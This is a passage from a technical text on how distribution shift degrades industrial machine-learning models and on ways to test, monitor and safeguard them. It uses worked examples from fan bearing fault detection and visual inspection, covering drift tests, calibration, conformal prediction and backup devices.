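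The inputs can change, faults can become more or less frequent, and the same signal can come to indicate a different condition. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) call a change in the inputs data drift and a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs concept drift. One event in a factory can cause several of these changes.

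| Cause | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remounted sensor | Inputs | The sensor is looser than before, so its readings fall |
| New product or material lot | Inputs and frequency of defects | A new steel reflects more light and cracks more often |
| Season | Inputs and sometimes frequency of faults | Cold grease changes the vibration and lubricates less well |
| Repair | Meaning of a signal | A healthy bearing of a new design makes a ringing sound that used to indicate damage |
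| Gradual wear | All three | An old fan vibrates more when healthy, fails more often and makes early damage harder to distinguish |

If faults become more frequent, the plant can become less safe even if the network works as well as before. Suppose the new supplier's bearings fail twice as often, so each fan has 0.4 faults a year instead of 0.2. If the network still misses one fault in 200, dangerous failures rise from 0.001 to 0.002 per fan per year, twice the tolerated rate. Counting bearing failures would reveal this change, but retesting the network would not.

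A change in what a signal means is the hardest shift to detect from sensor data, because the recordings can look the same as before. Someone has to open some of the new bearings to learn that the ringing no longer indicates damage.

### Why test results apply only to similar conditions

Suppose the network misses a fault with probability p in the tested conditions, and a share u of future faults occurs in a condition that nobody tested. If the network misses those faults with probability q, its overall probability of failure is

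(1 − u)p + uq

The test gives no information about q, the probability that the network misses a fault at a new fan speed, which could be as high as 1. If p, the probability of a miss at the tested speeds, is 0.005 and 2% of faults occur at a new speed, the overall probability of a miss could be about 0.025, five times the target. Even a network with p = 0.001 would have to detect about 80% of the faults at the new speed to stay within 0.005. Testing more faults at the old speeds would make the estimate of p more certain but would not narrow the range for q.

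Engineers sometimes have good reason to expect a small q, for example when the new speed lies between two tested ones. This expectation is an assumption about the machine and the network, and they can check it before release by holding out a speed they already have data for.

### A fault is also a change in the data

An anomaly detector for fans finds faults by looking for large changes in its inputs, which in many other uses of machine learning are only a problem with the data. It will miss failing bearings if it ignores too many of these changes, and it will stop healthy fans if it reacts to all of them.

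In *NFAD*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) measured how much deviations from normal appearance in images overlap with the effects of imaging conditions. An existing vision network described each small patch of an image with 768 numbers. The researchers altered the brightness, colour and background of normal images and found the 32 directions in which these numbers changed most. They then measured what share of the squared length of the difference between each patch and its expected normal appearance lay in those directions. The share would be about 4% if the difference were unrelated to imaging conditions. On pictures of aircraft engine blades, it was 42% for both defective and normal patches.

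The direction that separates the average defective patch from the average normal one overlapped even more, at 58%. Filtering out the effects of lighting and background therefore also removes some of the evidence of a defect.

### Measured losses in visual inspection

PatchCore, a widely used inspection method, stores descriptions of patches from normal images and scores a new image by its most unusual patch. In *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (2023), it reached an AUROC of 99.1% on MVTec AD, a standard set of product images, and 71.0% on AeBAD-S, which contains images of single engine blades. The 28.1-point difference may partly reflect shift, because three of the four AeBAD-S test groups have a new background, new lighting or a new camera position. However, Han, Chu and colleagues point out in *SPARC* (2026) that comparisons between datasets also reflect differences in products,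 defects, image geometry and overall difficulty.

The fourth AeBAD-S group has the same conditions as the 521 training images, which makes it possible to separate these effects. The table shows AUROC for PatchCore, Reverse Distillation, and MMR, the method introduced in the 2023 paper.

| Method | Same conditions | New background | New lighting | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.2% | 74.1% | 74.6% | 60.1% |
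| Reverse Distillation | 82.4% | 84.3% | 85.5% | 71.9% |
| MMR | 85.6% | 84.4% | 88.8% | 79.9% |

PatchCore scored only 75.2% before any shift, so the shift does not explain 23.9 of the 28.1 points. The new viewpoint lowered its score by 15.1 points, mainly because it gave normal blades higher anomaly scores, while the new background and lighting each lowered it by about one point or less. This comparison is also imperfect because each group contains different pictures. Two methods did better under new lighting than under the training conditions, which suggests that the defects in that group were easier to find.

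MVTec AD 2 allows a closer comparison. In *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) collected more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of object, including transparent and overlapping ones. One test set uses the regular lighting. According to MVTec, the software company that publishes the dataset, another shows the same scenes under varied lighting, so the objects and their defects are identical in both sets.

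*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several methods, including its own. The results are pixel-level F1 scores, so a method has to mark the right part of the image to score well.

| Method | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| SuperAD | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |

EfficientAD's score fell by almost half, and on images of rice it fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. PatchCore's score fell very little, but only because it had marked almost no defects correctly to begin with. SuperADD's average fell by about three points, but its score on metal cans fell from 11.6% to 0.4%, while its score on rice rose slightly. The mixed set also contains some lighting from the training data, so the loss under entirely new lighting could be larger. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that another method, MSFlow,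 lost 51.1% between the two sets on a different measure of how well it marks defects.

*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares lighting conditions for two versions of one model. Underexposed pictures lowered AUROC by 2.6 points for one version and 4.0 for the other, while overexposed pictures raised it slightly. Another lighting change lowered AUROC by 5.1 points for the first version and only 1.7 for the second, but the second version lost more than twice as much accuracy as the first in marking where the defects were. A supplier who claims that a model is "robust to lighting" therefore needs to specify the lighting change and the task.

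### Measured losses for machine faults

Jensen and colleagues tested, at five loads, how well detectors distinguish a healthy electric motor from one with a broken rotor bar. They trained the detectors first on healthy data from every load, then only on data from 0% and 25% load. The table gives AUROC for the best detector that uses one type of sensor and for their own method, which combines several types.

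| Test load | One sensor type, all loads in training | One sensor type, 0% and 25% only | Several types, all loads in training | Several types, 0% and 25% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| 75% | 0.980 | 0.428 | 0.947 | 0.870 |
| 100% | 0.684 | 0.235 | 0.730 | 0.605 |

The detector with one sensor type still worked well at 50% load but did worse than guessing at 75%. A team that tested only a small step outside its training conditions could easily have missed this failure. When the training data included loads on both sides of 75%, the same kind of detector scored 0.900 at 75%, so working between known conditions was much easier than working beyond them.

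The drop may partly reflect leakage at the familiar loads. The researchers shuffled their windows, so healthy training and test windows from the same load could be near neighbours. This could not happen at a load left out of training.

A detector can also work at each speed but fail when a single threshold has to cover all speeds. On another motor, the new method scored between 0.86 and 1.00 at each speed, but only 0.68 when the researchers pooled all speeds. This can happen if, for example, a detector gives healthy and faulty windows scores of 1 and 2 at low speed, and 5 and 6 at high speed. The faulty window scores higher at each speed, but a healthy window at high speed scores higher than a faulty one at low speed, so no single threshold separates the two conditions.

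New machines can reduce a model's accuracy more than new speeds do. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, trained one large model on public bearing data. It reached 99.4% accuracy on a mixture of ten datasets, and over 80% on most new conditions that lay between those in training. On the XJTU bearings, which were absent from its training data, its accuracy was 20.3%. With five labelled samples of each class from that dataset, accuracy rose to 95.6%.

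The improvement is impressive, but the fan plant could not easily repeat it because the plant lacks five samples of every fault type on a new machine. The samples would also have to come from different bearings than the test data.

### How much newer methods recover

Han and colleagues use up to eight images, taken under the new conditions, that someone has confirmed to be normal. These images differ from one another at each position, for example because of reflections. The method treats the directions in which they differ as harmless and removes them from every later image. Across MVTec AD 2 and AeBAD-S, this raised AUROC by an average of 13.8 points for the seven detectors whose image scores it can affect.

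The average combines very different gains across datasets. In the same experiments, PatchCore's score rose from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2, but only from 64.1% to 66.3% on AeBAD-S. When the researchers excluded all images of the calibration scenes from the test, the gains were smaller but still positive for most detectors. On datasets without a deliberate shift, the method made little difference and sometimes made results worse. It can also remove signs of a defect if the eight images differ because of that defect.

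Cao and colleagues' method needs no images from the new conditions. It removes the 32 directions they found by altering normal training images. Removing them also weakens the signal from defects, but it shrinks defective and normal patches by similar proportions, so the contrast between them hardly changes. The method reached 91.0% on AeBAD-S, compared with 84.7% for MMR in 2023. At 91.0%, a random normal image still scores higher than a random defective one about one time in eleven.

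Jensen and colleagues recovered much of the loss at 75% motor load by using several types of sensor. To set thresholds for a new condition, they assume that a machine that was healthy before the change is still healthy immediately afterwards. That assumption is reasonable when an operator changes the speed, but less safe when a fan restarts at a new speed after a repair, because the technician may have damaged the new bearing while fitting it.

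Each of these methods is designed for a particular kind of change, such as new lighting or a new load. Operators who use one still have to measure how much it helps with the changes that occur in their plant.

### Testing for shift before release

The most direct test is to leave a whole condition out of training and then test on it. The fan team could divide the 40 fans into five groups of eight, train on four groups and test on the fifth, and repeat this until it has tested on every group. It could do the same with the three speeds, and with whole sites if several plants supply data. It should examine the results for the lowest and highest speeds separately, because good results at the middle speed are weak evidence of how the model will perform outside the tested range.

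Each run produces a different network, so the results show how well networks trained this way perform under new conditions. The released network still needs its own test. If the networks fail at every left-out speed, the team can limit the operating domain to the speeds in the training data.

Sensor faults need another kind of test because the plant may have no recordings of them. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) lists worn sensors, communication outages, maintenance, synchronisation failures and data preparation mistakes among their causes. These faults corrupt the data without changing the machine, so an engineer can simulate them in stored recordings and keep the original labels. For example, a recording of a failing bearing keeps its "failing" label when the engineer lowers the sensor readings by 20%.

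The team should increase the severity of the shift in steps and plot the result. In this invented example, the team has 24 recorded faults and multiplies every reading by a factor below one. It counts each missed fault as zero hours of warning.

| Sensor reads low by | Missed faults out of 24 | Average warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 hours |
| 10% | 0 | 52 hours |
| 20% | 2 | 38 hours |
| 30% | 7 | 21 hours |
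| 40% | 15 | 8 hours |

The network loses warning time before it starts missing faults, so a table of missed faults alone would make a 10% error look harmless. The curve also shows how good the plant's sensor checks have to be. A monthly check that detects only errors above 25% would leave the network missing faults for weeks. Although 24 faults are far too few to prove a low failure rate, they are useful here because the team compares the same recordings with and without the error.

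The team should run the same test on healthy recordings to count false stops, then repeat it for noise, missing readings, stuck values and clock errors. It should also loosen a real sensor and record a damaged bearing, because a loose mounting may weaken some frequencies more than others, and multiplying every reading by 0.8 would not reproduce that.

A model that loses little accuracy during a fault can still be the worse choice. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* separately reports the error on clean data, the increase caused by a fault and the total error during the fault. Suppose one soft sensor's average error rises from 2 to 4 units when an input fails, while another's rises from 5 to 6. The second has the smaller increase, but the first is more accurate in both conditions. *Quantifying Robustness* (2025) found that simple linear models often predicted industrial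 data more accurately than complex networks under normal conditions but were less robust to disturbances. A team that chose between models on clean data alone could therefore pick one that performs poorly when a sensor fails.

### The Industrial AI Robustness Card

The Industrial AI Robustness Card, by Windmann and colleagues, is a template for recording these tests in a standard form. It has fields for the model version and dataset, the intended use, a description of the data and operating domain, the test results and known limitations. These fields correspond to documentation requirements in the EU AI Act.

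The card requires a catalogue of stress scenarios, preferably real ones, such as a particular batch, machine or operating mode. It recommends simulated faults where real examples are scarce. For each scenario, the team calculates the same performance measures as on the ordinary test data and compares the results. It then identifies the weakest scenarios, relates them to the operating domain and decides whether to improve the model, monitor the condition or accept the risk.

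The team also has to check the model's uncertainty estimates in each scenario. If a soft sensor gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, the team counts how often it does. A model that becomes less accurate is less dangerous if its ranges widen to match than if they stay the same width.

To demonstrate the card, the researchers filled one in for a soft sensor that forecasts penicillin concentration during fermentation. Such a sensor could reduce the need for slow, expensive laboratory tests. The card lets a user compare the current model's robustness with that of earlier versions. Most of the work went into organising the data and scenarios. After that, software could generate a new card for each version of a model.

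The fermentation data came from a simulation of an industrial process. The case therefore shows that the procedure is practical, but a manufacturer would need data from real batches to demonstrate that a soft sensor is robust in its own plant.

### Detecting a change in use

Stress tests cover only the changes that someone thought of, so plant operators also have to monitor for other changes once the network is running. They can compare recent recordings, as a group, with a reference set from the period when the network passed its tests. This differs from a safeguard that rejects unfamiliar inputs, which checks each input individually.

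Suppose these are the daily averages of vibration on one fan, in millimetres per second:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Running total g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The last row is a simple form of the Page–Hinkley test, which looks for the point at which an average changes. Each day, the program calculates

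g(today) = max(0, g(yesterday) + x − μ − δ)

Here x is the day's reading, μ is the normal average (2.0) and δ is an allowance for ordinary variation (0.1). Readings below 2.1 reduce the total, which can't fall below zero, and readings above 2.1 increase it. If the alarm level is 1.0, the program reports a change on day 7, the fourth day of higher vibration. With an alarm level of 0.4, the program would report the change on day 5, but a single reading of 2.6 would also trigger the alarm.

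Many versions of the test calculate μ from recent readings, which can cause them to miss a gradual change. If the plant resets μ every week and vibration rises by 0.05 a week, the readings stay within the allowance and the total never grows. A fixed μ from the original test period would reveal the change within a few weeks.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two whole distributions. For any value v, F(v) is the share of readings at or below v, and the test uses the largest difference between the two shares:

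D = max |F₁(v) − F₂(v)|

All three readings from days 1 to 3 are below 2.2 and all four from days 4 to 7 are above it, so D is 1, the highest possible value. If the later readings were all around 10, D would still be 1, but the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that one set has to shift to match the other, would rise from 0.4 millimetres per second to about 8.

With large amounts of data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect differences too small to matter. For two independent samples of 57,600 windows, the fleet's daily output, a D of about 0.008 is enough to reach the usual 5% significance level. Successive windows from one fan are also not independent, so ordinary day-to-day variation will exceed that threshold far more than 5% of the time. Even if the false alarm rate were exactly 5%, comparing ten measurements on each of 40 fans daily would produce about 20 false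 drift alarms a day.

The plant can set more useful limits by checking how much measurements vary between healthy weeks at the same speed and in the same season. It should also compare combinations of measurements, not just single ones.

### Telling a failure from a harmless change

The seven vibration readings could be caused by a refitted sensor, dust on the fan wheel or a failing bearing. No calculation on the readings alone can distinguish the three, so someone has to consult other information, such as the maintenance log.

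Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, studied this problem on a simulated steel mill that rolls strip to the required thickness. The mill's settings change with each type of product, which can alter the sensor data as much as a failed roll or bearing would. Treating both kinds of change as failures stops production unnecessarily, but a system that adapts to both is more dangerous because it can learn to accept a failure as normal.

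The method has three steps. First, a version of the Page–Hinkley test, applied to a measure of difference across all the sensors, detects a change. A second program then adapts the anomaly detector using a small number of labelled examples from the new conditions. A third calculates how much each sensor contributes to the adapted detector's decisions and plots this over time.

In one example of a degrading bearing, the contribution of one motor current changed sign when the failure began. An engineer who knows this current matters for detecting bearing damage would have reason to investigate. The method leaves the final decision to the engineer, who also considers the raw signals and recent repairs. The example is encouraging but limited, because it comes from a simulator and the engineer has to know which sensors matter. The detector has already adapted by the time the engineer sees the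 plot, so a plant should keep the old version running until someone has ruled out a failure.

### Why a drift alarm does not show that performance has fallen

Even when the machine is healthy, a change in the inputs can affect the network seriously or not at all. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that drift measures correlate only weakly with losses in performance. Losing a whole group of inputs can have little effect on performance, while a short delay in one important input can reduce it considerably.

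One proposal is to recreate the observed change in older data with known labels and measure the model's performance there. To do this correctly, engineers have to know what caused the change. The proposal's main example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded activity may fall because customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a database fault has replaced some counts with zero, although those customers are as active as before.

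The study compared two ways of estimating the model's current F1 score. One gives more weight to old customers who resemble the current ones, which assumes that the customers have changed. The other alters the old customers' records but keeps their labels, which assumes that the way data are recorded has changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate and the error from assuming that performance stayed the same.

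| Actual cause | Assume no change in performance | Assume that customers changed | Assume that recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but was worse than making no estimate when it was wrong. Neither method worked when both changes happened together, so the researchers track faults in the data system separately and recreate both changes. This generally gave better estimates in experiments on real datasets with simulated faults. The same reasoning applies to industrial sensors, although none of this work involved them.

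Suppose average vibration across the fans falls by 20%. If the sensors have started to read low, the team can multiply its stored fault recordings by 0.8, and the stress-test table shows that the network then misses 2 of 24 faults. If the fans are running more slowly, the team should instead give more weight to stored recordings from the low speed. If the network detected every fault in those recordings, the change may be harmless. The drift alarm would be the same in both cases, but only the sensor problem needs a repair.

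To tell the two apart, the plant needs records of more than vibration. Fan speed from the motor controller would show whether the fans have slowed down. A log of sensor work, missing readings and software updates would help find measurement faults.

Performance can also fall without triggering a drift alarm. Windows from failing bearings make up only about 0.4% of a year's data. If every future fault produced a completely different vibration pattern, the distribution of all windows would change by a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of at most 0.004. Ordinary seasonal variation could easily hide a change this small, even if the network could no longer detect any faults.

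### Sampling cases to find out the truth

The only direct way to measure current performance is to get the correct answers for some recent cases. Naveed and colleagues note that these are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers use drift as a substitute. How easily a plant can obtain correct answers depends on the task.

A laboratory can check a soft sensor by analysing a sample every day and comparing the result with the sensor's estimate. In product inspection, someone can recheck parts that the camera system passed. If 300 randomly chosen passed parts contain no defects, the share of defective parts among all those passed is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The plant should draw a new sample after a change of material, because the earlier result may not apply to parts made from the new material.

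The plant may also want to examine parts with scores close to the threshold, or parts that look unlike the training data. These are more likely to reveal errors, but including them with the random sample would distort the estimated error rate, so the plant should keep them separate.

Random checks are much less useful for the fans. Each fan develops one fault every five years and takes about a week to go from first damage to failure, so the chance that a particular fan is failing at a given moment is about 0.4%. If technicians opened ten fans at random, they would find a failing bearing in only about one in 26 rounds of checks, even if the network was missing every fault.

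A better approach after a change is to test the network on cases with known answers. If the plant switches to a new type of sensor, technicians can fit one to the spare fan, install several healthy bearings and several with known damage in turn, and check whether the network raises an alarm only for the damaged ones. This test can show within a day that the change has made the network miss obvious damage. Even if the network passes, natural faults may look different from the test damage, so the plant should keep every failed bearing and compare its condition with the network's scores from the bearing's last weeks in use. If the network does poorly, the plant should check whether repairing a sensor would solve the problem before considering retraining.

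## Safeguards while the model is running

Drift monitors compare batches of recordings, so they may reveal a change only days after it begins. A safeguard checks each output as it appears, before the plant relies on it. On the fans, safeguards most need to catch failing bearings that the network reports as healthy. Some safeguards use signs of uncertainty from the network, while others, such as a separate vibration switch, work independently of the network.

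### What the National Academies report asks for

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US National Academies committee, compares an image classifier that is right 97% of the time with a common safety requirement of one error in a billion. The comparison is loose, because safety engineers usually state such requirements per hour of operation, not per image. The committee concluded that if a model cannot reach the target alone, the system around it has to make up the difference. This applies to the fans too, although their target of one failure in 200 faults is far less strict.

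The report presents findings and ten research gaps instead of a formal list of recommendations. Its main advice to designers and regulators is as follows:

- Each learned component should quantify its own uncertainty and have a detector for inputs unlike its training data. The system also needs a way to recognise that it has left its operating domain.
- When uncertainty is high, the system should act more cautiously or collect more data.
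- A separate team should verify the component with its own data, measure its performance in each operating scenario, and check that it does not rely on irrelevant clues.
- Manufacturers should demonstrate safety before a system comes into broad use, and an independent body should analyse incidents, including near misses.

Several of the research gaps concern these abilities. For example, the committee found no general method for calibrating uncertainty in complex predictions. Designers therefore have to check how well each safeguard works on their own data.

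### Calibrated confidence

A network's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right. For example, 90% of the windows it classifies as faulty with 90% confidence should actually be faulty.

Engineers can often improve calibration by adjusting one number after training. Suppose the network calculates a raw score z for "faulty" and converts it to a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

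Temperature scaling divides the model's raw score by a temperature T before converting it to a confidence. With T set to 1, a raw score of 3 gives a confidence of 95%. If only 82% of windows with that score turn out to be faulty, setting T to 2 lowers the confidence to 82%. The method needs little data because T is the only number to set. It does not correct any verdicts at a threshold of 50%, because a positive raw score gives a confidence above 50% at any temperature.

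The National Academies committee emphasises that calibration data should resemble the data in use as closely as possible. Fault frequency is a common problem. Suppose the fan team calibrates the network on equal numbers of healthy and faulty windows, while only 0.4% of windows in use are faulty. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in the calibration data, but in use the odds become

9 × 0.004 / 0.996 ≈ 0.036

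so only about 3.5% of these windows would really be faulty. The team can correct for this if it knows how common faults are.

### Ensembles and dropout

An output can be doubtful because the picture is blurred or because the defect is new to the network. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noisy observations, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty is critical in inspection because defects are scarce and a classifier can be confidently wrong about a type missing from its training data.

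An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty by running several separately trained networks on the same input and measuring how much they disagree. In the earlier example of two fan networks trained with different random seeds, a damaged bearing at low speed scored 0.7 on one and 0.2 on the other. The average, 0.45, is below the threshold of 0.5, so a system that only averaged the scores would leave the fan running and miss the useful warning, which is the large difference between them.

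Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that uses fewer resources because it needs only one network. Dropout normally applies only during training, but this method leaves it on in use. The computer processes the same window perhaps 50 times, each time with different units switched off, and treats the spread of the results as the uncertainty. The results vary from run to run unless engineers fix the random choices. They would have to do this to meet a rule like the one in draft Annex 22 that identical inputs give identical outputs.

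Ensembles tend to be better calibrated and more robust, according to *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection*, but need more computing time and memory. That matters little for the fans, where there is only one window to process each minute. The larger problem is that networks trained on the same data can miss the same faults. If none of the training data include cage faults, all the networks may classify a cracked cage as healthy.

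### Sending doubtful cases to people

*Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* (Wiggerthale and Reich, December 2025) combines these methods for steel inspection. Two different networks, each trained on a different half of the training images, classify steel surfaces as defect-free or as having one of four defect types. The system sends an image to a person if the networks disagree, if dropout shows high uncertainty in either one, or if the brightness is outside the range set for the predicted class.

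In the final test, the system classified about 96% of images correctly. Only six of the misclassified images triggered no warning, and two of these showed defective steel that would have passed inspection. Wiggerthale and Reich report that fewer than 0.1% of all images were misclassified without a warning, which implies a test set of more than 6,000 images.

They do not report how many images the final system sent to people. An earlier version, whose networks were 85% and 88% accurate, flagged 1,665 images, or roughly a quarter of the test set. Retraining raised the accuracies to about 97% and 98%, so the final share was probably lower. It was still at least about 4%, because the system misclassified about that share of the images and flagged nearly all of them.

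The result is probably too optimistic for new images. After the first round, the researchers examined the flagged test images and found that about 34% had unusual exposure, compared with 2.4% of the others. They retrained the networks to handle such exposure, then tested them on the same images, which is a form of data leakage. The 0.1% is also a share of all images, so the share of defective steel that passed would be higher.

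The number of cases sent to people matters as much as the number of errors caught, because a system could catch every error by flagging every case. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes another steel classifier, which refers any image with a confidence below 90% to a person. The rule caught both of the classifier's errors in a test of 270 images, but it referred 237 of them (88%). Referring 237 images at random would have caught both errors 77% of the time.

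Poor calibration explains much of this. The network was right on all 223 images where its confidence was between 60% and 90%, and both errors were among the 14 images below 60%. A 60% threshold would have caught the same errors with far less work, but the team could have known this only after seeing the results.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A network's uncertainty can be low even when it has too little information to classify an image. Wiggerthale and Reich hid most of each steel image and gradually revealed the most influential pixels. With about 5% of the pixels visible, one network's uncertainty was around 0.05, as low as with the whole image. It rose to 0.28 with a quarter of the pixels visible, then fell again. They interpret this as normal for a reliable model. But the network has no class for "cannot tell", so it could classify a nearly blank image as defect-free steel.

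A separate detector can check whether an input resembles the training data, for example by measuring its distance from the nearest training examples. It usually compares features extracted by a network rather than the raw readings. The National Academies committee explains that this can fail because training produces only the features a task requires, so a new kind of object may differ from known ones in a way those features do not represent.

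Suppose the fan network learned to separate healthy bearings from outer-ring faults by measuring high-pitched ringing. A cracked cage that produces only a slow rattle might have almost the same features as a healthy bearing, and the detector would report nothing unusual. Training on more varied data makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

To test such a detector, the team can leave some known faults out of training and count how many of them it flags. But as the committee points out, nobody can check before release whether those faults represent the new ones that will occur in use.

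Results on real products also vary. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) compared 19 anomaly detectors on reflective metal parts and found none that was consistently robust. Changes in image preparation improved the performance of some detectors and worsened that of others. A good benchmark score therefore justifies trying a detector, but the plant still has to test it on its own parts.

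Some limits of the operating domain do not require a learned detector. The motor controller already reports the fan's speed, and a thermometer can show whether the air is between −10 and 40 °C. A few lines of ordinary code can compare these values with the limits, and engineers can verify that code in the usual way.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single label, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Mei, Li and colleagues (2025) applied it to bearings in *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*.

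The method needs N labelled calibration examples that played no part in training. For each one, the computer calculates how badly the correct label fits, as 1 minus the network's confidence in it. It then calculates the same score for every possible label of a new window. The p-value of a label y is

p(y) = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the score for y + 1) / (N + 1)

and the set contains every label with a p-value above the chosen risk α.

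In this invented example, N is 99 and α is 0.1:

| Label | Network's confidence | Score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.68 | 0.32 | 40 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Outer-ring fault | 0.30 | 0.70 | 14 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Cage fault | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.03 | No |

The network alone would output "healthy", but the set also contains an outer-ring fault, so the plant should investigate. If the set contained only "healthy", the fan could keep running. An empty set would mean that no known label fits, which is also a reason for caution.

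The set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds even for a poor network, but it requires the calibration examples and the new window to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. The score of the new window's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The set leaves out the correct label only if that score is among the ten highest, which happens at most 10% of the time.

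This probability is an average over all windows, which is a serious weakness when faults are rare. Because so few fan windows are faulty, sets that always contained only "healthy" would meet a 90% guarantee and still miss every fault. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows the same weakness on medical images, where the guarantee did not hold for individual classes.

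The plant can calibrate conformal prediction separately for faults, using one score per fault episode, but this takes many real faults. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of faults, so a risk of 0.005 requires at least 199 faults, which would take the fleet about 25 years to collect. Even then, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and there is a 37% chance that the plant's own set leads to a miss rate above 0.005. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 598 faults, the same number needed to show a miss rate below 0.005 with 95% confidence in a test with no misses.

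Mei and colleagues trained five networks on bearings from one test rig and tested them on another. The networks were right only 24% to 36% of the time, while random guessing among the four labels would be right 25% of the time. At a risk of 10%, the sets contained the correct label about as often as required, but they held between 3.0 and 3.8 of the four labels on average. Sets this large correctly show that the network's predictions for the new rig are very uncertain, but they do not help a technician decide what to do.

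The researchers took their calibration examples from half of the test data, so they did not test what happens when conditions change after calibration. They also state that their method falsely reports a fault for at most a fraction α of healthy windows. Their decision rule does not guarantee this, because it reports a fault whenever the set contains any fault label, even if it also contains "healthy". With sets this large, the rule would report a fault for at least two-thirds of all windows.

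### How shift breaks the guarantee

If the fans change after calibration, the new windows are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), the prediction sets can then miss the correct label more often than the guarantee allows. This can happen even if only the mix of familiar conditions changes. According to *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), the guarantee can fail if difficult cases become more common, as might happen on the fans if a new supplier's bearings had more cage faults.

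The clearest measurements come from medicine. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, prediction sets that should have contained the correct label 90% of the time did so only 22% to 25% of the time on patients from another source. One model gave a single label for every patient, which suggested certainty, but the label was wrong for about three-quarters of them. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the share of sets containing the correct label ranged from 84% to almost 100% in validation, and from 12% to 100% after the COVID-19 pandemic began and changed the data.

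That study also tested an adaptive method that adjusts the sets over time. It restored the promised rate under severe shift but made the sets much less informative. Standard drift tests detected a shift in every task but could not distinguish the harmless cases from the disastrous ones.

A plant can still use the promised rate as an alarm if it regularly learns the right answers. Suppose a soft sensor gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, and a laboratory checks it once a day. Over 20 days, about 18 laboratory values should lie within the range. If only 14 do, the plant should stop relying on the ranges, because a result that low would occur only about 1% of the time if the 90% rate still held. The fans have no such daily check because technicians rarely learn a bearing's true condition.

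### A conventional device beside the network

All these methods depend on new data resembling the data engineers already have. Two textbook chapters, *Safety* and *Planning for Mistakes*, therefore recommend treating the model as an unreliable component and designing the system to stay safe when the model is wrong. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports similar advice from Thomas Dietterich, a member of the National Academies committee, who said at a webinar on the committee's report that a system needs to detect probable mistakes and switch to a more reliable backup.

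On the fans, the backup could be a mechanical vibration switch that cuts the power above a fixed limit. It can work beside the network, so that either device can stop the fan at any time, or behind it, with a limit high enough that the switch acts only if the network has failed to stop the fan earlier. The limit must still be low enough to stop the fan before the wheel breaks up. In both arrangements, the network should be able to stop the fan but never override the switch.

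Peleska and colleagues use a similar separation in their design for driverless freight trains. Neural networks only help detect obstacles. The train is controlled by conventional software, which engineers can certify under existing railway standards. If the detection units disagree, the system takes the safe option. It also slows the train when position data become less accurate. Engineers define these reactions in advance, so the train's response to a doubtful output does not depend on another learned model.

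Plausibility checks catch bad sensor data before it reaches the network. At 1,500 revolutions a minute, a fan turns 25 times a second, so its vibration should contain a component at 25 hertz. If that component is missing while the motor controller reports full speed, the sensor has probably failed or come loose. A sensor that reads 20% low would still pass this check, and in the invented stress test the network began to miss faults at that level. Comparing its readings with those of a second sensor on the same bearing housing could reveal the error.

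Other checks examine the output. Kaiser and colleagues describe a service that holds a copy of the network and periodically recalculates its results. This can reveal a damaged processor or an attack on the controller, but not errors in the network itself, because the copy makes the same mistakes.

Every check needs a defined response. This is usually to put the machine into a safe state, which is a condition the plant can reach and maintain without endangering anyone. For most of the fans, the safe state is to be stopped, but the paint-shop fan can stop only after spraying has stopped or a standby fan has started.

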